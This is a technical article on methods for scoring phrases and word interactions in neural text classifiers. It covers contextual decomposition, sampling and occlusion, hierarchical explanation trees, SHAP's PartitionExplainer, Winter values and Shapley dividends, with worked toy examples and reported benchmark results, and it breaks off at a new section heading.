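Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, designed contextual decomposition for the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a common type of language model before transformers. An LSTM reads one word at a time and carries two vectors forward, a cell state $c_t$ that serves as memory and a hidden state $h_t$. Three gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$, vectors of numbers between 0 and 1, control how much it forgets, stores and passes on. Each gate applies the sigmoid function $\sigma$ to a weighted sum of the current word $x_t$, the previous hidden state and a constant (the bias). The candidate update $g_t$ does the same with tanh, which returns numbers between −1 and 1. The states are then

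$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate.

Contextual decomposition splits each state into two parts, $h_t = \beta_t + \gamma_t$ and $c_t = \beta^c_t + \gamma^c_t$, where $\beta$ comes only from the phrase and $\gamma$ contains everything that involves, even partly, a word outside the phrase. Both parts start at zero, and each operation in the network has a rule for passing them on.

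A linear layer preserves the split between $\beta$ and $\gamma$, since $V h = V\beta + V\gamma$. The current word's term is added to $V\beta$ if the word belongs to the phrase and to $V\gamma$ if it doesn't. The bias remains a separate third term, $\zeta$, for now.

An activation function such as tanh doesn't split by itself. Murdoch and colleagues therefore add the parts in every possible order and average what each one changes. They found that the results improve if the bias always comes first. For any activation $a$, the phrase's part is then

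$$\beta' = \tfrac12\bigl[a(\beta+\zeta) - a(\zeta)\bigr] + \tfrac12\bigl[a(\beta+\gamma+\zeta) - a(\gamma+\zeta)\bigr].$$

This is a Shapley calculation inside a single neuron, with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ as the two players. The full LSTM version treats the current word and the earlier part of the phrase as separate terms, so it averages over a few more orderings.

A gate multiplies two sums. Expanding $(\beta^a+\gamma^a+\zeta^a)\odot(\beta^b+\gamma^b+\zeta^b)$ gives nine products, and the phrase gets three of them:

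$$\beta = \beta^a \odot \beta^b + \beta^a \odot \zeta^b + \zeta^a \odot \beta^b.$$

The other six go to $\gamma$, including the product of the two biases. Murdoch and colleagues make one exception and multiply both parts by the whole output gate $o_t$, because splitting it did not improve the results. The phrase's score is $W\beta_T$, where $W$ is the output layer's weight matrix and $T$ is the last word. Adding $W\gamma_T$ gives the model's logit exactly.

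Anyone implementing the method from the appendix should check its general formula for $\gamma^f_t$, the remainder after the forget gate. The printed condition selects words inside the phrase, but the derivation requires words outside it.

### One pass by hand

A made-up LSTM with one memory cell illustrates the rules on the text "not good". Its forget and output gates always equal 0.5, and its output weight is 4. After "not", the memory holds −0.4. At the next step, "good" adds 1 to the input of $g_t$, and the hidden state left by "not" adds −2. The input gate is 0.88, of which 0.50 comes from the bias and 0.38 from "good". The table traces the score of "good".

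| Step | From "good" ($\beta$) | Remainder ($\gamma$) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input to $g_t$ | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| After tanh | 0.48 | −1.24 | −0.76 |
| Times the input gate, 0.88 | 0.42 | −1.10 | −0.67 |
| Plus half of the old memory | 0.42 | −1.30 | −0.87 |
| After the second tanh | 0.28 | −0.98 | −0.70 |
| Times the output gate and weight | 0.56 | −1.96 | −1.40 |

In the second row, "good" raises tanh by 0.76 if it is added first (from 0 to 0.76) and by 0.20 if it is added after "not" (from −0.96 to −0.76). The average is 0.48.

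The model's output is −1.40, yet "good" scores +0.56. Leave-one-out gives it −0.22, because replacing "good" with zeros raises the output from −1.40 to −1.19. Both scores are correct, but the first measures the word's contribution to the calculation, while the second measures how the output changes without it.

Scoring "not" on the same text gives −1.33. The product of the input gate's 0.38 from "good" and the −1.24 from "not" involves both words, so it goes to the remainder. The phrase "not good" covers the whole text, so it gets the full −1.40. Murdoch and colleagues define the interaction as the phrase's score minus the scores of its parts, which here is $-1.40 - (-1.33) - 0.56 = -0.63$.

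The same procedure can score a word that a tokenizer has split, or a phrase of several such words. All the pieces go into $\beta$ from the start, so the word or phrase gets one score without a rule for combining the pieces' scores.

### The test on opposing phrases

Murdoch and colleagues trained LSTMs on two sets of reviews. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) contains film reviews of 2 to 52 words, and people labelled the sentiment of each phrase in each sentence's grammatical tree. The other set, from Yelp, has labels only for whole reviews.

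The first check covered single words, where contextual decomposition showed no clear advantage. A logistic regression on word counts gives each word a fixed weight, and the LSTM's word scores should broadly agree with these weights. On SST, the correlation with these weights was 0.76 for contextual decomposition, 0.72 for integrated gradients, and at most 0.51 for the other methods. On Yelp, contextual decomposition came second with 0.52, behind cell decomposition, an earlier LSTM method, with 0.56.

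In the phrase "used to be my favorite" from a Yelp review, contextual decomposition scored "my favorite" as strongly positive and "used to be" as strongly negative. The four other methods scored "favorite" as neutral or strongly negative.

To test this pattern more widely, Murdoch and colleagues collected SST reviews in which a phrase that makes up one third to two thirds of the review's length has the opposite label to the whole review. They compared the scores of the positive and negative phrases using a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. It ranges from 0 (no separation in the expected direction) to 1 (complete separation).

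| Method | Separation |
|---|---|
| Contextual decomposition | 0.74 |
| Gradient times input | 0.61 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.33 |
| Cell decomposition | 0 |

Murdoch and colleagues scored a phrase by adding up the word scores from integrated gradients, cell decomposition or gradient times input. Integrated gradients gave 87% of the positive phrases a negative score, and cell decomposition gave higher scores to the negative phrases than to the positive ones.

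The test favours methods that score a phrase apart from its review. Integrated gradients divides the model's output for the whole review among its words. A positive phrase in a negative review may well have lowered that output, as "It's easy to love" does if it only sets up the "but" that follows, and a negative score would then be correct for what the method measures. The labels also record how people read the phrases, and the LSTM, which is 87.2% accurate on whole reviews, may have treated some of them differently.

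Negation gave a more direct test of composition. Murdoch and colleagues calculated interaction scores for phrases that negate something negative, such as "isn't a bad film", and phrases that negate something positive, such as "isn't very interesting". Contextual decomposition clearly separated the two types, and their scores lay at the outer edges of the distribution of all interactions. Leave-one-out also found some of these interactions, but its scores for the two types overlapped around zero.

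One can also compare phrases by their vectors $\beta_T$ before converting them to scores. With the vectors averaged over the data, the nearest neighbours of "not bad" were "never dull" and "n't drag". This evidence is anecdotal, but it suggests that the LSTM had learned a general treatment of negation instead of memorising individual phrases.

A cheaper decomposition, REAT, comes from Du, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Attribution of Recurrent Neural Network Predictions via Additive Decomposition*. It tracks how much of the hidden state survives each step. If a fraction $\alpha_t$ of the old state carries over at word $t$, a phrase from word $q$ to word $r$ scores

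$$S = W\Bigl[\Bigl(h_r - \prod_{j=q}^{r}\alpha_j \odot h_{q-1}\Bigr)\odot\prod_{k=r+1}^{T}\alpha_k\Bigr].$$

The term in round brackets is what the phrase added to the state, and the last product is the fraction of it that remains after the later words. One ordinary run of the model usually gives all the numbers needed. The formula is exact for the GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM, and approximate for the LSTM. The phrase's score always equals the sum of its words' scores, because the intermediate states cancel in the sum. A word's score can depend on the words before it, so "dislike" may score positive after "not", but the phrase's score adds no interaction beyond what those word scores already include.

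### The dependence on outside words

Jin and colleagues object that contextual decomposition doesn't keep the influence of other words out of $\beta$, as it is meant to. If it did, a phrase would score the same in any text, but the rule for activations contains $\gamma$, which depends on the other words. In the made-up LSTM, "good" scores 0.56 after "not" and 1.17 after a word that leaves the memory at zero. The difference comes from the tanh steps, since "good" has less effect where "not" has already pushed the neuron close to its limit. A later version of the method, which builds trees of phrases, drops $\gamma$ from this rule but divides each bias in proportion to the sizes of $\beta$ and $\gamma$, so its scores still depend on the context.

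Jin and colleagues argue that this dependence undermines the calculation of interactions. Measuring the interaction between "not" and "good" requires a score for each word that doesn't already include the other's effect. They therefore define a phrase's importance as its average effect over many possible contexts. Since few phrases occur often enough in a dataset to average over real examples, they use a small language model to generate the surrounding words.

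Their first method, sampling and contextual decomposition, changes only the rule for activations. It replaces $N$ words around the phrase with $K$ different samples and records the total input $h$ that each activation receives in each sampled text. The phrase's part is then

$$\beta' = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[a(h_k) - a(h_k - \beta)\bigr].$$

Suppose we sample 20 words to come before "good" in the made-up LSTM, and 19 of them leave the memory at zero while the other is "not". In the first tanh step, "good" then gets an average score of $(19 \times 0.76 + 0.20)/20 = 0.73$, compared with 0.48 under the original rule.

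The second method, sampling and occlusion, doesn't need the inside of the model. Let $\tilde x_k$ be the text with the $k$-th sample in place of the $N$ neighbouring words, and $\tilde x_k \setminus p$ the same text with padding tokens in place of the phrase $p$. The phrase's score is the average difference in the model's output $s$:

$$\phi(p) = \frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl[s(\tilde x_k) - s(\tilde x_k \setminus p)\bigr].$$

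This score is the effect of removing the phrase as one unit, averaged over sampled neighbouring words. With the same 20 samples, removing "good" lowers the output by 1.17 in 19 texts and raises it by 0.22 in one, so its score is 1.10. Ordinary leave-one-out on "not good" gives it −0.22.

The score now describes the usual effect of "good" in this model rather than its effect in this review. That makes it useful for explaining how phrases combine, but a poor guide to the effect of deleting the word. The scores also don't add up to the output. They still depend partly on context, because words more than $N$ positions away stay in place and the language model samples neighbours that fit both the phrase and these distant words.

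### Correlations with human phrase labels

Jin and colleagues tested the methods on a one-layer LSTM and on BERT, using SST reviews, Yelp reviews and TACRED, a dataset for identifying the relation between two people or organisations in a sentence. The LSTM classified 82% of the SST reviews correctly and BERT 92%. Neither model was trained on the phrase labels, so Jin and colleagues could compare the phrase scores with those labels. For each phrase in the grammatical trees, they sampled ten neighbouring words 20 times, using a language model they had trained on the same reviews. The table gives the correlation between the scores and the human labels.

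| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling and occlusion | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Sampling and contextual decomposition | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| GradSHAP, an additive gradient method | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Phrase alone as input | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Average over real occurrences in the data | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Removing the phrase from the actual text | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| Tree version of contextual decomposition | 0.37 | 0.19 |
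| Contextual decomposition | 0.31 | 0.47 |

On BERT, sampling and occlusion clearly does best. Sampling also nearly doubles contextual decomposition's correlation with the labels, which supports the objection to the original rule. But GradSHAP, which adds up word scores, does as well as the sampling-based decomposition, so much of the agreement with the labels doesn't require a method that captures interactions between words. Many phrases in a review contain one strong word and no negation, and adding up word scores is enough for those.

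On the LSTM, the differences are small. Feeding the phrase alone to the model gives a correlation of 0.56, about the same as sampling and occlusion. Jin and colleagues showed that this shortcut is risky by training another LSTM on the same data plus single words with the opposite labels. Its accuracy on whole reviews stayed the same, but the correlation for phrases fed alone fell from 0.56 to 0.09. The correlation for single words, measured against the weights of a linear model, fell to −0.38. Both sampling methods stayed above 0.60 for words and 0.55 for phrases. A model can therefore respond to a fragment alone quite differently from how it uses that fragment in a sentence.

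The correlations rose with the number of samples. They also rose with the number of replaced neighbours at first, then levelled off. Replacing the neighbours with padding tokens worked much worse than sampling real words. Jin and colleagues also tried replacing the phrase itself with sampled text instead of padding, but found no evidence of an improvement.

In a further test, people ranked explanations by how much each one helped them trust the model. Sampling and occlusion ranked significantly higher than the tree version of contextual decomposition and GradSHAP for BERT on SST. The sampling-based decomposition ranked highest for the LSTM on TACRED. Trust is a weak criterion because a plausible explanation can increase it without being accurate. The correlations have a similar weakness, since a method that returned the human labels would score a perfect 1 without revealing anything about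 the model.

### What transformers require

A transformer has no forget gate, but it has two operations that the LSTM rules don't cover. In attention, each position takes a softmax-weighted average of vectors (the values) from other positions. Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so each output coordinate depends on every input coordinate.

In *Attention vs non-attention for a Shapley-based explanation method*, Kersten, Jumelet and colleagues (2021) wrote rules for softmax and layer normalisation. They tested them on a recurrent model with a single attention layer, using a variant of contextual decomposition that divides the interactions differently. Both rules keep the phrase strictly separate from the rest, so its part is $\mathrm{softmax}(\beta)$ after a softmax and $\mathrm{LN}(\beta)$, without the bias, after layer normalisation.

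The results were poor for plural subjects. For English sentences like "The boys at the car greet", the attention model gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one in 82.5% of cases, but the subject's score was higher for the correct form in only 8.8% of cases. With an LSTM, the figures were 93.3% and 54.6%. Kersten and colleagues do not identify the cause. The normalisation rule may contribute, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of a vector. If $\beta$ shrinks to a hundredth of its length, $\mathrm{LN}(\beta)$ stays the same, so a phrase with very little influence before the layer still has a full-sized part after it.

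Other methods avoid this by holding the standard deviation fixed at its value for the whole vector. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) explains that layer normalisation is then a linear map plus a constant, so it divides exactly between the two parts and keeps their relative sizes. Jin and colleagues used a similar shortcut for short phrases and got better results with it. They also did not decompose softmax functions.

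Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretation through Contextual Decomposition in Transformers*, apply the same idea to attention. They keep the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ whole and split only the values. Position $i$ then receives

$$\beta_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\beta^v_j, \qquad \gamma_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,\gamma^v_j.$$

The earlier rule applies to activations. If a ReLU neuron receives 2 from the phrase and −3 from the rest, its output is 0, but the phrase gets $\tfrac12[2 + (0 - 0)] = 1$ and the rest gets −1.

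Fixing the attention weights ignores a word's influence on those weights. If "not" works by making the model attend less to "good", the decomposition gives "not" no credit for the shift. Instead, the score for "good" falls, since a drop in its weight from 0.6 to 0.2 cuts its contribution to a third. The weights also depend on all the words in the text, so the objection by Jin and colleagues applies here too.

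Hsu and colleagues tested the method on BERT models for film reviews and news topics. The highest-scoring phrases, such as "a deep and meaningful film" and "but lead nowhere", had the expected sentiment. However, even a moderately accurate method should find clear cases at the extremes of a whole dataset. The study gives no correlation with the phrase labels, so we can't tell whether this version does better on BERT than the correlation of 0.31 that Jin and colleagues measured for theirs.

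They also showed eleven graduate students explanations from a good model and from a copy with partly scrambled weights. The students picked the better model more often with contextual decomposition than with LIME or SHAP, and their accuracy with LIME and SHAP was close to chance. Integrated gradients did about as well as contextual decomposition on film reviews and better on news topics.

### Current models

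Contextual decomposition has since been extended from phrases to the parts of a model. Hsu and colleagues also applied it to GPT-2 small to find the attention heads behind a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. One decomposition takes about as much computation as one run of the model and less than three times the memory. Hsu and colleagues note that the two parts of the decomposition can become numerically unstable over many steps, especially when they have opposite signs. At each affected coordinate, the researchers set one part to zero and give the other the sum. Such corrections could matter for phrase scores on models with dozens of layers, and would need testing.

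Related decompositions now exist for current language models, mostly for single tokens. DePass, the method by Hong and colleagues that can give a word's pieces one shared part, also keeps the attention weights fixed. *FrugalPrompt* (2025), a paper on shortening prompts, describes DecompX, which carries a separate vector for each token through all layers and replaces each activation function with a linear approximation. Because every step is then linear, a phrase's part is the sum of its tokens' parts, so DecompX can't show an interaction such as negation.

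No published test appears to have used contextual decomposition or sampling and occlusion to score phrases on a language model from 2025 or 2026. Recent work on large models mostly uses other methods. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists gradient scores, faster estimates of leave-one-out, and simple models fitted to the effects of removing passages. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares gradient methods and learned masks on Llama and Qwen models, but it scores the models' internal components instead of phrases.

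Sampling and occlusion is the easier phrase method to apply to a new model, because it needs only the model's outputs and a source of plausible neighbours for the phrase. Any current language model can generate these neighbours from the phrase and the rest of the text. The method takes $2K$ runs per phrase, where $K$ is the number of samples. The sentence about Sylvain has 13 units and 91 possible spans, so scoring every span with 20 samples takes 3,640 runs. Contextual decomposition would take 91 modified runs, but it would also need new code for each model architecture.

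On a current model, a new neighbour can change how the tokenizer splits the phrase, so it is best to discard samples in which the phrase's own tokens change. Reporting the spread of the differences next to their average shows whether a phrase's effect is stable or depends on its neighbours. "Good" in the made-up LSTM, for example, has an average effect of 1.10, but 19 of the 20 differences behind it are 1.17 and the other is −0.22.

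## Building a tree of phrases

Scoring all 91 spans of the sentence about Sylvain gives too many overlapping scores to read easily. A tree narrows the spans down to phrases that nest inside one another. If every phrase divides into two parts, a tree over the sentence's 13 units has only 12 phrases, counting the whole sentence. The methods below differ mainly in how they choose those 12.

The review "Not very good" allows two trees, one that groups "very good" and one that groups "not very". Suppose a model classifies the review as negative and its score measures the evidence for that label, so praise gets a negative score.

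| Words kept | Score for "negative" |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| not | 0 |
| very | 0 |
| good | −1 |
| not very | 0 |
| very good | −3 |
| not good | 1 |
| not very good | 2 |

The model treats "very good" as strong praise, and "not" turns it into a complaint.

### Growing phrases word by word

Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD) builds the tree from the bottom up, scoring phrases with contextual decomposition (Singh, Murdoch and Yu, 2018, *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*).

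1. Score each word and put it in a queue.
2. Take the highest-scoring entry out of the queue, along with any others that score nearly as high, and add them to the tree.
3. Extend each of these phrases by one neighbouring word, once on the left and once on the right.
4. Put the extended phrases in the queue, ranked by how much the extra word raised the score.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the tree contains every word.

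Singh and colleagues call the rise in step 4 an interaction score, but it is only the extended phrase's score minus the original phrase's. The interaction that Murdoch and colleagues defined for contextual decomposition also subtracts the score of the added word. Without that subtraction, a strong word ranks high next to any neighbour. If "superb" scores 3 and "film" scores 0, extending "film" to "superb film" raises the score by 3 even if the two words don't interact.

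The procedure works with any score for groups of words, so we can use the table's scores instead of contextual decomposition. If we rank groups by evidence for "positive" (the table with its signs reversed), "good" leaves the queue first. Adding "very" raises its score by 2, so "very good" comes next and "not" joins last. If we rank groups by evidence for "negative", "not" and "very" leave first, then "not very", and "good" joins last. So the tree depends on which class the user asks about, even for the same model and text.

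Singh and colleagues ran ACD on an LSTM that classified 86.2% of the SST film reviews correctly. One tree helped them diagnose an error. The LSTM correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and "n't lift this heartfelt enterprise out of the ordinary" as negative, but wrongly scored the two phrases together as positive. A list of word scores would not show that the error arose when the phrases were combined.

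They also asked eleven graduate students to tell an accurate LSTM from a copy with a quarter of its weights shuffled. On SST, the students did better than chance only when using ACD or plain contextual decomposition. The difference between those two was not significant, so the tree brought no clear benefit on this task. The students ranked ACD significantly higher for trust, but Jin and colleagues found that ACD's version of contextual decomposition agreed poorly with human phrase labels.

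### Cutting where the parts interact least

*Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (Chen, Zheng and Ji, 2020) presents HEDGE, which works in the opposite direction, starting from the whole text and cutting it into smaller and smaller spans.

1. Treat the whole text as one span.
2. For every possible cut in every current span, calculate the interaction between the parts on its left and right.
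3. Make the cut with the lowest interaction.
4. Score each of the two new spans by running the model on that span alone and subtracting the highest output for any other label from the output for the predicted label.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until only single words remain.

The interaction in step 2 is the output with both parts present, minus the output with each part alone, plus the output with neither. HEDGE averages this number over the presence and absence of other spans. To limit the number of runs, it varies only two neighbouring spans. It replaces absent words with padding.

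In the example, the cut "not | very good" has an interaction of $2 - 0 - (-3) + 0 = 5$, and the cut "not very | good" has $2 - 0 - (-1) + 0 = 3$. HEDGE makes the second cut because its interaction is lower. It reports 0 for "not very" and −1 for "good", but never scores "very good", the phrase that would show the reversal. "Very" and "good" have a joint effect of −2 against the model's prediction, which lowers the interaction across the cut that separates them. HEDGE therefore tends to break up phrases whose words reinforce each other against the prediction.

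HEDGE can still find the right phrase when the interaction between words supports the model's prediction. In one positive review, BERT correctly predicted "positive" and HEDGE isolated "not a bad" in its first step. An LSTM misclassified the same review, and HEDGE's tree for that model showed no interaction between "not" and "bad".

Chen and colleagues tested HEDGE on an LSTM, a convolutional network and BERT, using SST and IMDB film reviews. Deleting the highest-scoring 20% of words lowered BERT's probability for its prediction by 0.479 on SST, compared with 0.464 for leave-one-out and 0.462 for sampled Shapley values. On IMDB the drops were 0.411, 0.335 and 0.355, in the same order. These results support the word scores from step 4 but are little evidence about the tree, because they took the deleted words from its lowest level.

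A second test, which bears more directly on phrases, measured how far the probability fell when the words of the top-scoring phrase were scattered to random positions in the review. On the LSTM, the average drop on SST was 0.020 for HEDGE's phrases and 0.015 for ACD's, and on IMDB it was 0.050 for HEDGE's and 0.038 for ACD's. On BERT, the drop for HEDGE's phrases on SST was 0.124, which suggests that BERT relies more on word order within these phrases than the LSTM does.

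Nine crowdworkers then guessed the LSTM's prediction for 100 IMDB reviews from only the top word or phrase, up to five words long. They matched the model 89% of the time with HEDGE, 85% with LIME, 82% with leave-one-out and 68% with ACD. LIME and leave-one-out score single words, so using phrases added a few points at most. For BERT, the rate with HEDGE was only 75%.

Chen and colleagues also tried building the tree from the bottom up, merging the spans with the strongest interaction instead of cutting at the weakest. For the review "a waste of good performance", this version joined "waste" and "good" only at the last step, while the top-down version isolated "waste of good". They attribute the difference to errors in the interaction scores, which are larger when the text is in many small pieces and accumulate as the pieces merge.

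HEDGE scores spans by running the model on fragments, a shortcut that failed on Jin and colleagues' retrained LSTM. One could keep HEDGE's tree but rescore its phrases with sampling and occlusion.

### Taking the tree from a parser

A parser, a program that analyses grammar, can build a tree without using the model. Chen and colleagues mention an earlier proposal by Chen and Jordan (2019) to use a linguistic tree for text classification. Such a tree gives the same phrases for every model, which helps when comparing models with different tokenizers.

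*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses a dependency tree to choose which subsets of words to run through the model. In this tree, each word is attached to the word it modifies. The main word of the sentence, often the verb, is at level 1, the words that modify it are at level 2, and so on.

1. Parse the sentence and note each word's level.
2. For each level, allow the sets that contain all words from higher levels and any selection of words from that level. Also allow the empty set.
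3. To score a word, take the allowed sets for its own level and all higher levels that don't contain it.
4. Average the change in the next token's probability when the word joins each of these sets, with equal weights.

A variant, SyntaxShap-W, divides each score by the word's level in the tree, on the assumption that words near the top matter more. Both versions score words rather than phrases, and the scores don't add up to the output.

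In "Not very good", suppose the parser puts "good" at level 1 and the other two words at level 2. "Good" can then join only the empty set, so it scores −1. "Not" can join the empty set, "good" or "very good", so it scores $(0 + 2 + 5)/3 = 2.33$. "Very" scores −0.33. The three scores sum to 1, although the model's output is 2. If the parser instead makes "not" a child of "very", the score for "very" falls to −1, because "very" no longer joins any set that contains "not".

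Amara and colleagues tested SyntaxShap on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, using English sentences of 5 to 15 tokens from three datasets. They kept the top-scoring half of the words and measured how much probability the model's ten most likely next tokens lost, with a smaller loss being better.

| Method | Mistral 7B (Negation, Generics, ROCStories) | GPT-2 (same datasets) |
|---|---|---|
| SyntaxShap | 0.499, 0.638, 0.612 | 0.273, 0.350, 0.357 |
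| SHAP's PartitionExplainer | 0.599, 0.708, 0.667 | 0.462, 0.546, 0.551 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.684, 0.786, 0.723 | 0.251, 0.283, 0.284 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.594, 0.760, 0.705 | 0.239, 0.257, 0.253 |
| Random scores | 0.574, 0.711, 0.657 | 0.501, 0.572, 0.578 |

SyntaxShap beats the PartitionExplainer everywhere and does best on Mistral, but loses to the two simpler methods on GPT-2. The Mistral results call for caution, because leave-one-out and sampled Shapley values do worse than random scores there on all three datasets. Either both methods fail badly on Mistral or the test doesn't measure what it should. Half of a ten-word sentence is odd input, and a method could do well only because the words it keeps happen to be grammatical.

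Amara and colleagues also looked at 22 sentences in which Mistral's next token ignored a negation, as in "A father is not a father". SyntaxShap ranked the negation as the most important word in more than 80% of them. The researchers conclude that the model's reasoning differs from what people expect, but a method that overrates negations would give the same result.

Amara and colleagues limit the method to one sentence at a time and to simple English, because the parser they use makes more mistakes in other languages.

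### A tree fixed before the model runs

SHAP's PartitionExplainer, the library's default for text, calculates Shapley-type scores on a tree, using the code in *_partition.py*. The user can supply the tree. Otherwise SHAP builds one from the tokens, and a comment in its code, quoted in the blog post *shap 中 PartitionExplainer 原理解读与官方demo的调试笔记*, describes it as a clustering meant to follow sentence structure.

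1. Run the model on the full text and on the text with everything masked. The difference is the effect of the top node.
2. Take the node with the largest effect from the queue. Run the model twice more, adding only its left part to the current context and then only its right part.
3. Calculate four effects: each part without the other, and each part with the other present. Give each effect half the weight of the node and put it in the queue.
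4. When a single token comes out of the queue, add its weighted effect to its score.
5. Stop when the queue is empty or the limit on model runs, 500 by default, is reached.

Every phrase at depth $l$ appears in $2^l$ contexts, because each phrase above it had a sibling that was either present or absent. A balanced tree has $2^l$ phrases at that depth, so step 2 happens $4^l$ times there. For $M$ tokens, the total, without the two runs in step 1, is

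$$2\,(1 + 4 + 16 + \dots) = \tfrac{2}{3}(M^2 - 1).$$

According to SHAP's documentation, the number of runs grows quadratically with the number of tokens when the tree is balanced. Sixteen tokens take 172 runs, compared with 65,536 for exact Shapley values. If each fork splits off a single token, the number goes back to $2^M$ for $M$ tokens, so a lopsided tree from a parser or from HEDGE can require very many runs.

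A balanced tree over 32 tokens needs 684 runs, which exceeds the default limit. When the runs are used up, SHAP divides each phrase's remaining effect equally among its tokens. In the tree "not very | good", stopping after the first split leaves 1.5 on "not very", so each word gets 0.75. With enough runs, "not" gets 1.75 and "very" gets −0.25. Neighbouring tokens can therefore get equal scores just because the calculation stopped early.

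The notebook *SHAP's Partition explainer* defends this behaviour for text, where it makes sense to credit a run of neighbouring tokens together, but not for tables of data. The library also returns values for whole phrases, which are better to display than the divided values. Another risk is that a chunk containing both strong praise and strong criticism may never be split, because its net effect can be close to zero and the explainer splits chunks with the largest effects first.

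To help with word scores, the user can make the tree's lowest forks join the pieces of each word and mark those forks with a negative distance. The code then stops there and never runs the model on part of a word. It splits each word's score equally among its pieces, so the pieces' scores add up to the word's score.

### Owen values or Winter values

SHAP's documentation says that the PartitionExplainer returns Owen values. But the Owen value allows only one layer of groups, and Fulop points out that a tree has groups within groups, so the right name is the Winter value, after a 1989 extension by Eyal Winter. Winter's example was trade, with free-trade areas made up of countries, countries of states, and states of regions. The PartitionExplainer covers the special case in which every group has exactly two parts.

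SHAP's developers have discussed the same point. A proposed SHAP code change would add Owen and Winter values for user-defined groups with any number of parts, and SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* labels the existing method's output "binary winter values". More important than the name, Fulop reports that a phrase's total does not depend on how the tree divides the phrase internally. Splitting "very good" into two words therefore leaves the phrase's score unchanged, though changing how the tree groups the rest of the text can change it.

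### How much the tree changes the scores

The example shows the effect. Each row below uses the same model and the same eight outputs.

| Calculation | not | very | good | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, no tree | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Winter values, "not \| very good" | 2.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 2 |
| Winter values, "not very \| good" | 1.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 2 |
| SyntaxShap | 2.33 | −0.33 | −1 | 1 |

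The word "good" supports the negative verdict in one tree and opposes it in another, so a reader who sees only one row could easily mistake the sign of its attribution for a fact about the model.

Any tree splits a dividend shared by two units in half, but the split of a dividend shared by three units depends on the grouping. The three words here share a dividend of 3, and "good" gets 1 of it without a tree, 0.75 when it is grouped with "very", and 1.5 when the other two words are grouped. If a model had only single and pairwise effects, every tree would give the plain Shapley values.

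Fulop found that Winter values stayed close to exact Shapley values for most samples on a house-price model with eight features. Text is a harder case because negation, degree words and the words they modify often interact in groups of three. Running the PartitionExplainer on two reasonable trees, with enough model runs to finish both, shows how much the scores depend on the choice of tree.

A fixed tree can also separate words that belong together. In *ShapBPT*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism for images, which SHAP cuts into rectangles regardless of their content. Isolating an object can then take many cuts, and each extra level of a balanced tree multiplies the number of model runs by about four. Their trees merge neighbouring regions of similar colour before the model runs, and they report that the scores converge on the object after fewer runs. The equivalent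 for text is a tree that splits at phrase boundaries.

### Grouping words that are not neighbours

ACD and HEDGE show only continuous spans. In "not a film I would call good", "not" and "good" together determine the verdict, but the only continuous span that contains both is the whole fragment. The restriction makes trees easy to read and keeps the search small. A span of 13 words can be divided in two in 12 ways, but in 4,095 ways if the groups need not be continuous. When merging starts from 13 separate words, the number of pairs to check rises from 12 to 78 without the restriction.

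According to *PE* (2024), a paper on building text hierarchies quickly, Ju and colleagues (2023) dropped this restriction, which they call the connecting rule, and chose the groups with a greedy search. *PE* criticises that search for being slow, and both it and HEDGE for ignoring syntax and meaning.

The other two methods do not need adjacent words. SyntaxShap's allowed sets follow levels of grammar, so "not" and "good" can be present without the words between them. The PartitionExplainer's recursion accepts any grouping that the user's tree specifies, so a user could put "not" and "good" under one fork and the remaining words under another, and read the pair's score from that fork. This can test a pair the user already suspects but can't find one, and the scores depend on the assumption, built into the tree, that the two words belong together.

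## Measuring interactions between words and spans

A phrase tree shows which words a model combines, but a phrase's score mixes the effects of its individual words with the effect of combining them. An interaction score isolates the effect of combining words, which don't have to be adjacent.

### Dividends

Dividends, the joint effects that remain after subtracting those of smaller sets, come directly from the model's outputs on partial texts. With $v(T)$ as the output when only the units in $T$ are present, the dividend of a set $S$ is

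$$a(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|T|}\, v(T).$$

For a pair, this is the output with both units, minus the output with each unit alone, plus the output with neither. For "not unhelpful", the calculation is:

| Tokens | Calculation | Dividend |
|---|---|---|
| not | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| un | 0 − 0 | 0 |
| helpful | 2 − 0 | 2 |
| not, un | 0 − 0 − 0 + 0 | 0 |
| not, helpful | −1 − 0 − 2 + 0 | −3 |
| un, helpful | −2 − 0 − 2 + 0 | −4 |
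| not, un, helpful | 1 − (0 − 1 − 2) + (0 + 0 + 2) − 0 | 6 |

The −4 comes from the prefix "un", which changes the score from 2 to −2. The 6 reflects the double negation. If "not" and "un" lowered the score of "helpful" by the same amounts together as they do separately, the text would score 2 − 3 − 4 = −5. It actually scores 1, which is 6 higher.

Adding the dividends of all sets inside a text gives the model's output for that text. "Unhelpful" gets 2 − 4 = −2, and the full phrase gets 2 − 3 − 4 + 6 = 1. Dividing each dividend equally among its members gives the token Shapley values:

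$$\phi_{\text{not}} = -\tfrac32 + \tfrac63 = 0.5, \qquad \phi_{\text{un}} = -\tfrac42 + \tfrac63 = 0, \qquad \phi_{\text{helpful}} = 2 - \tfrac32 - \tfrac42 + \tfrac63 = 0.5.$$

### Three ways to score a pair

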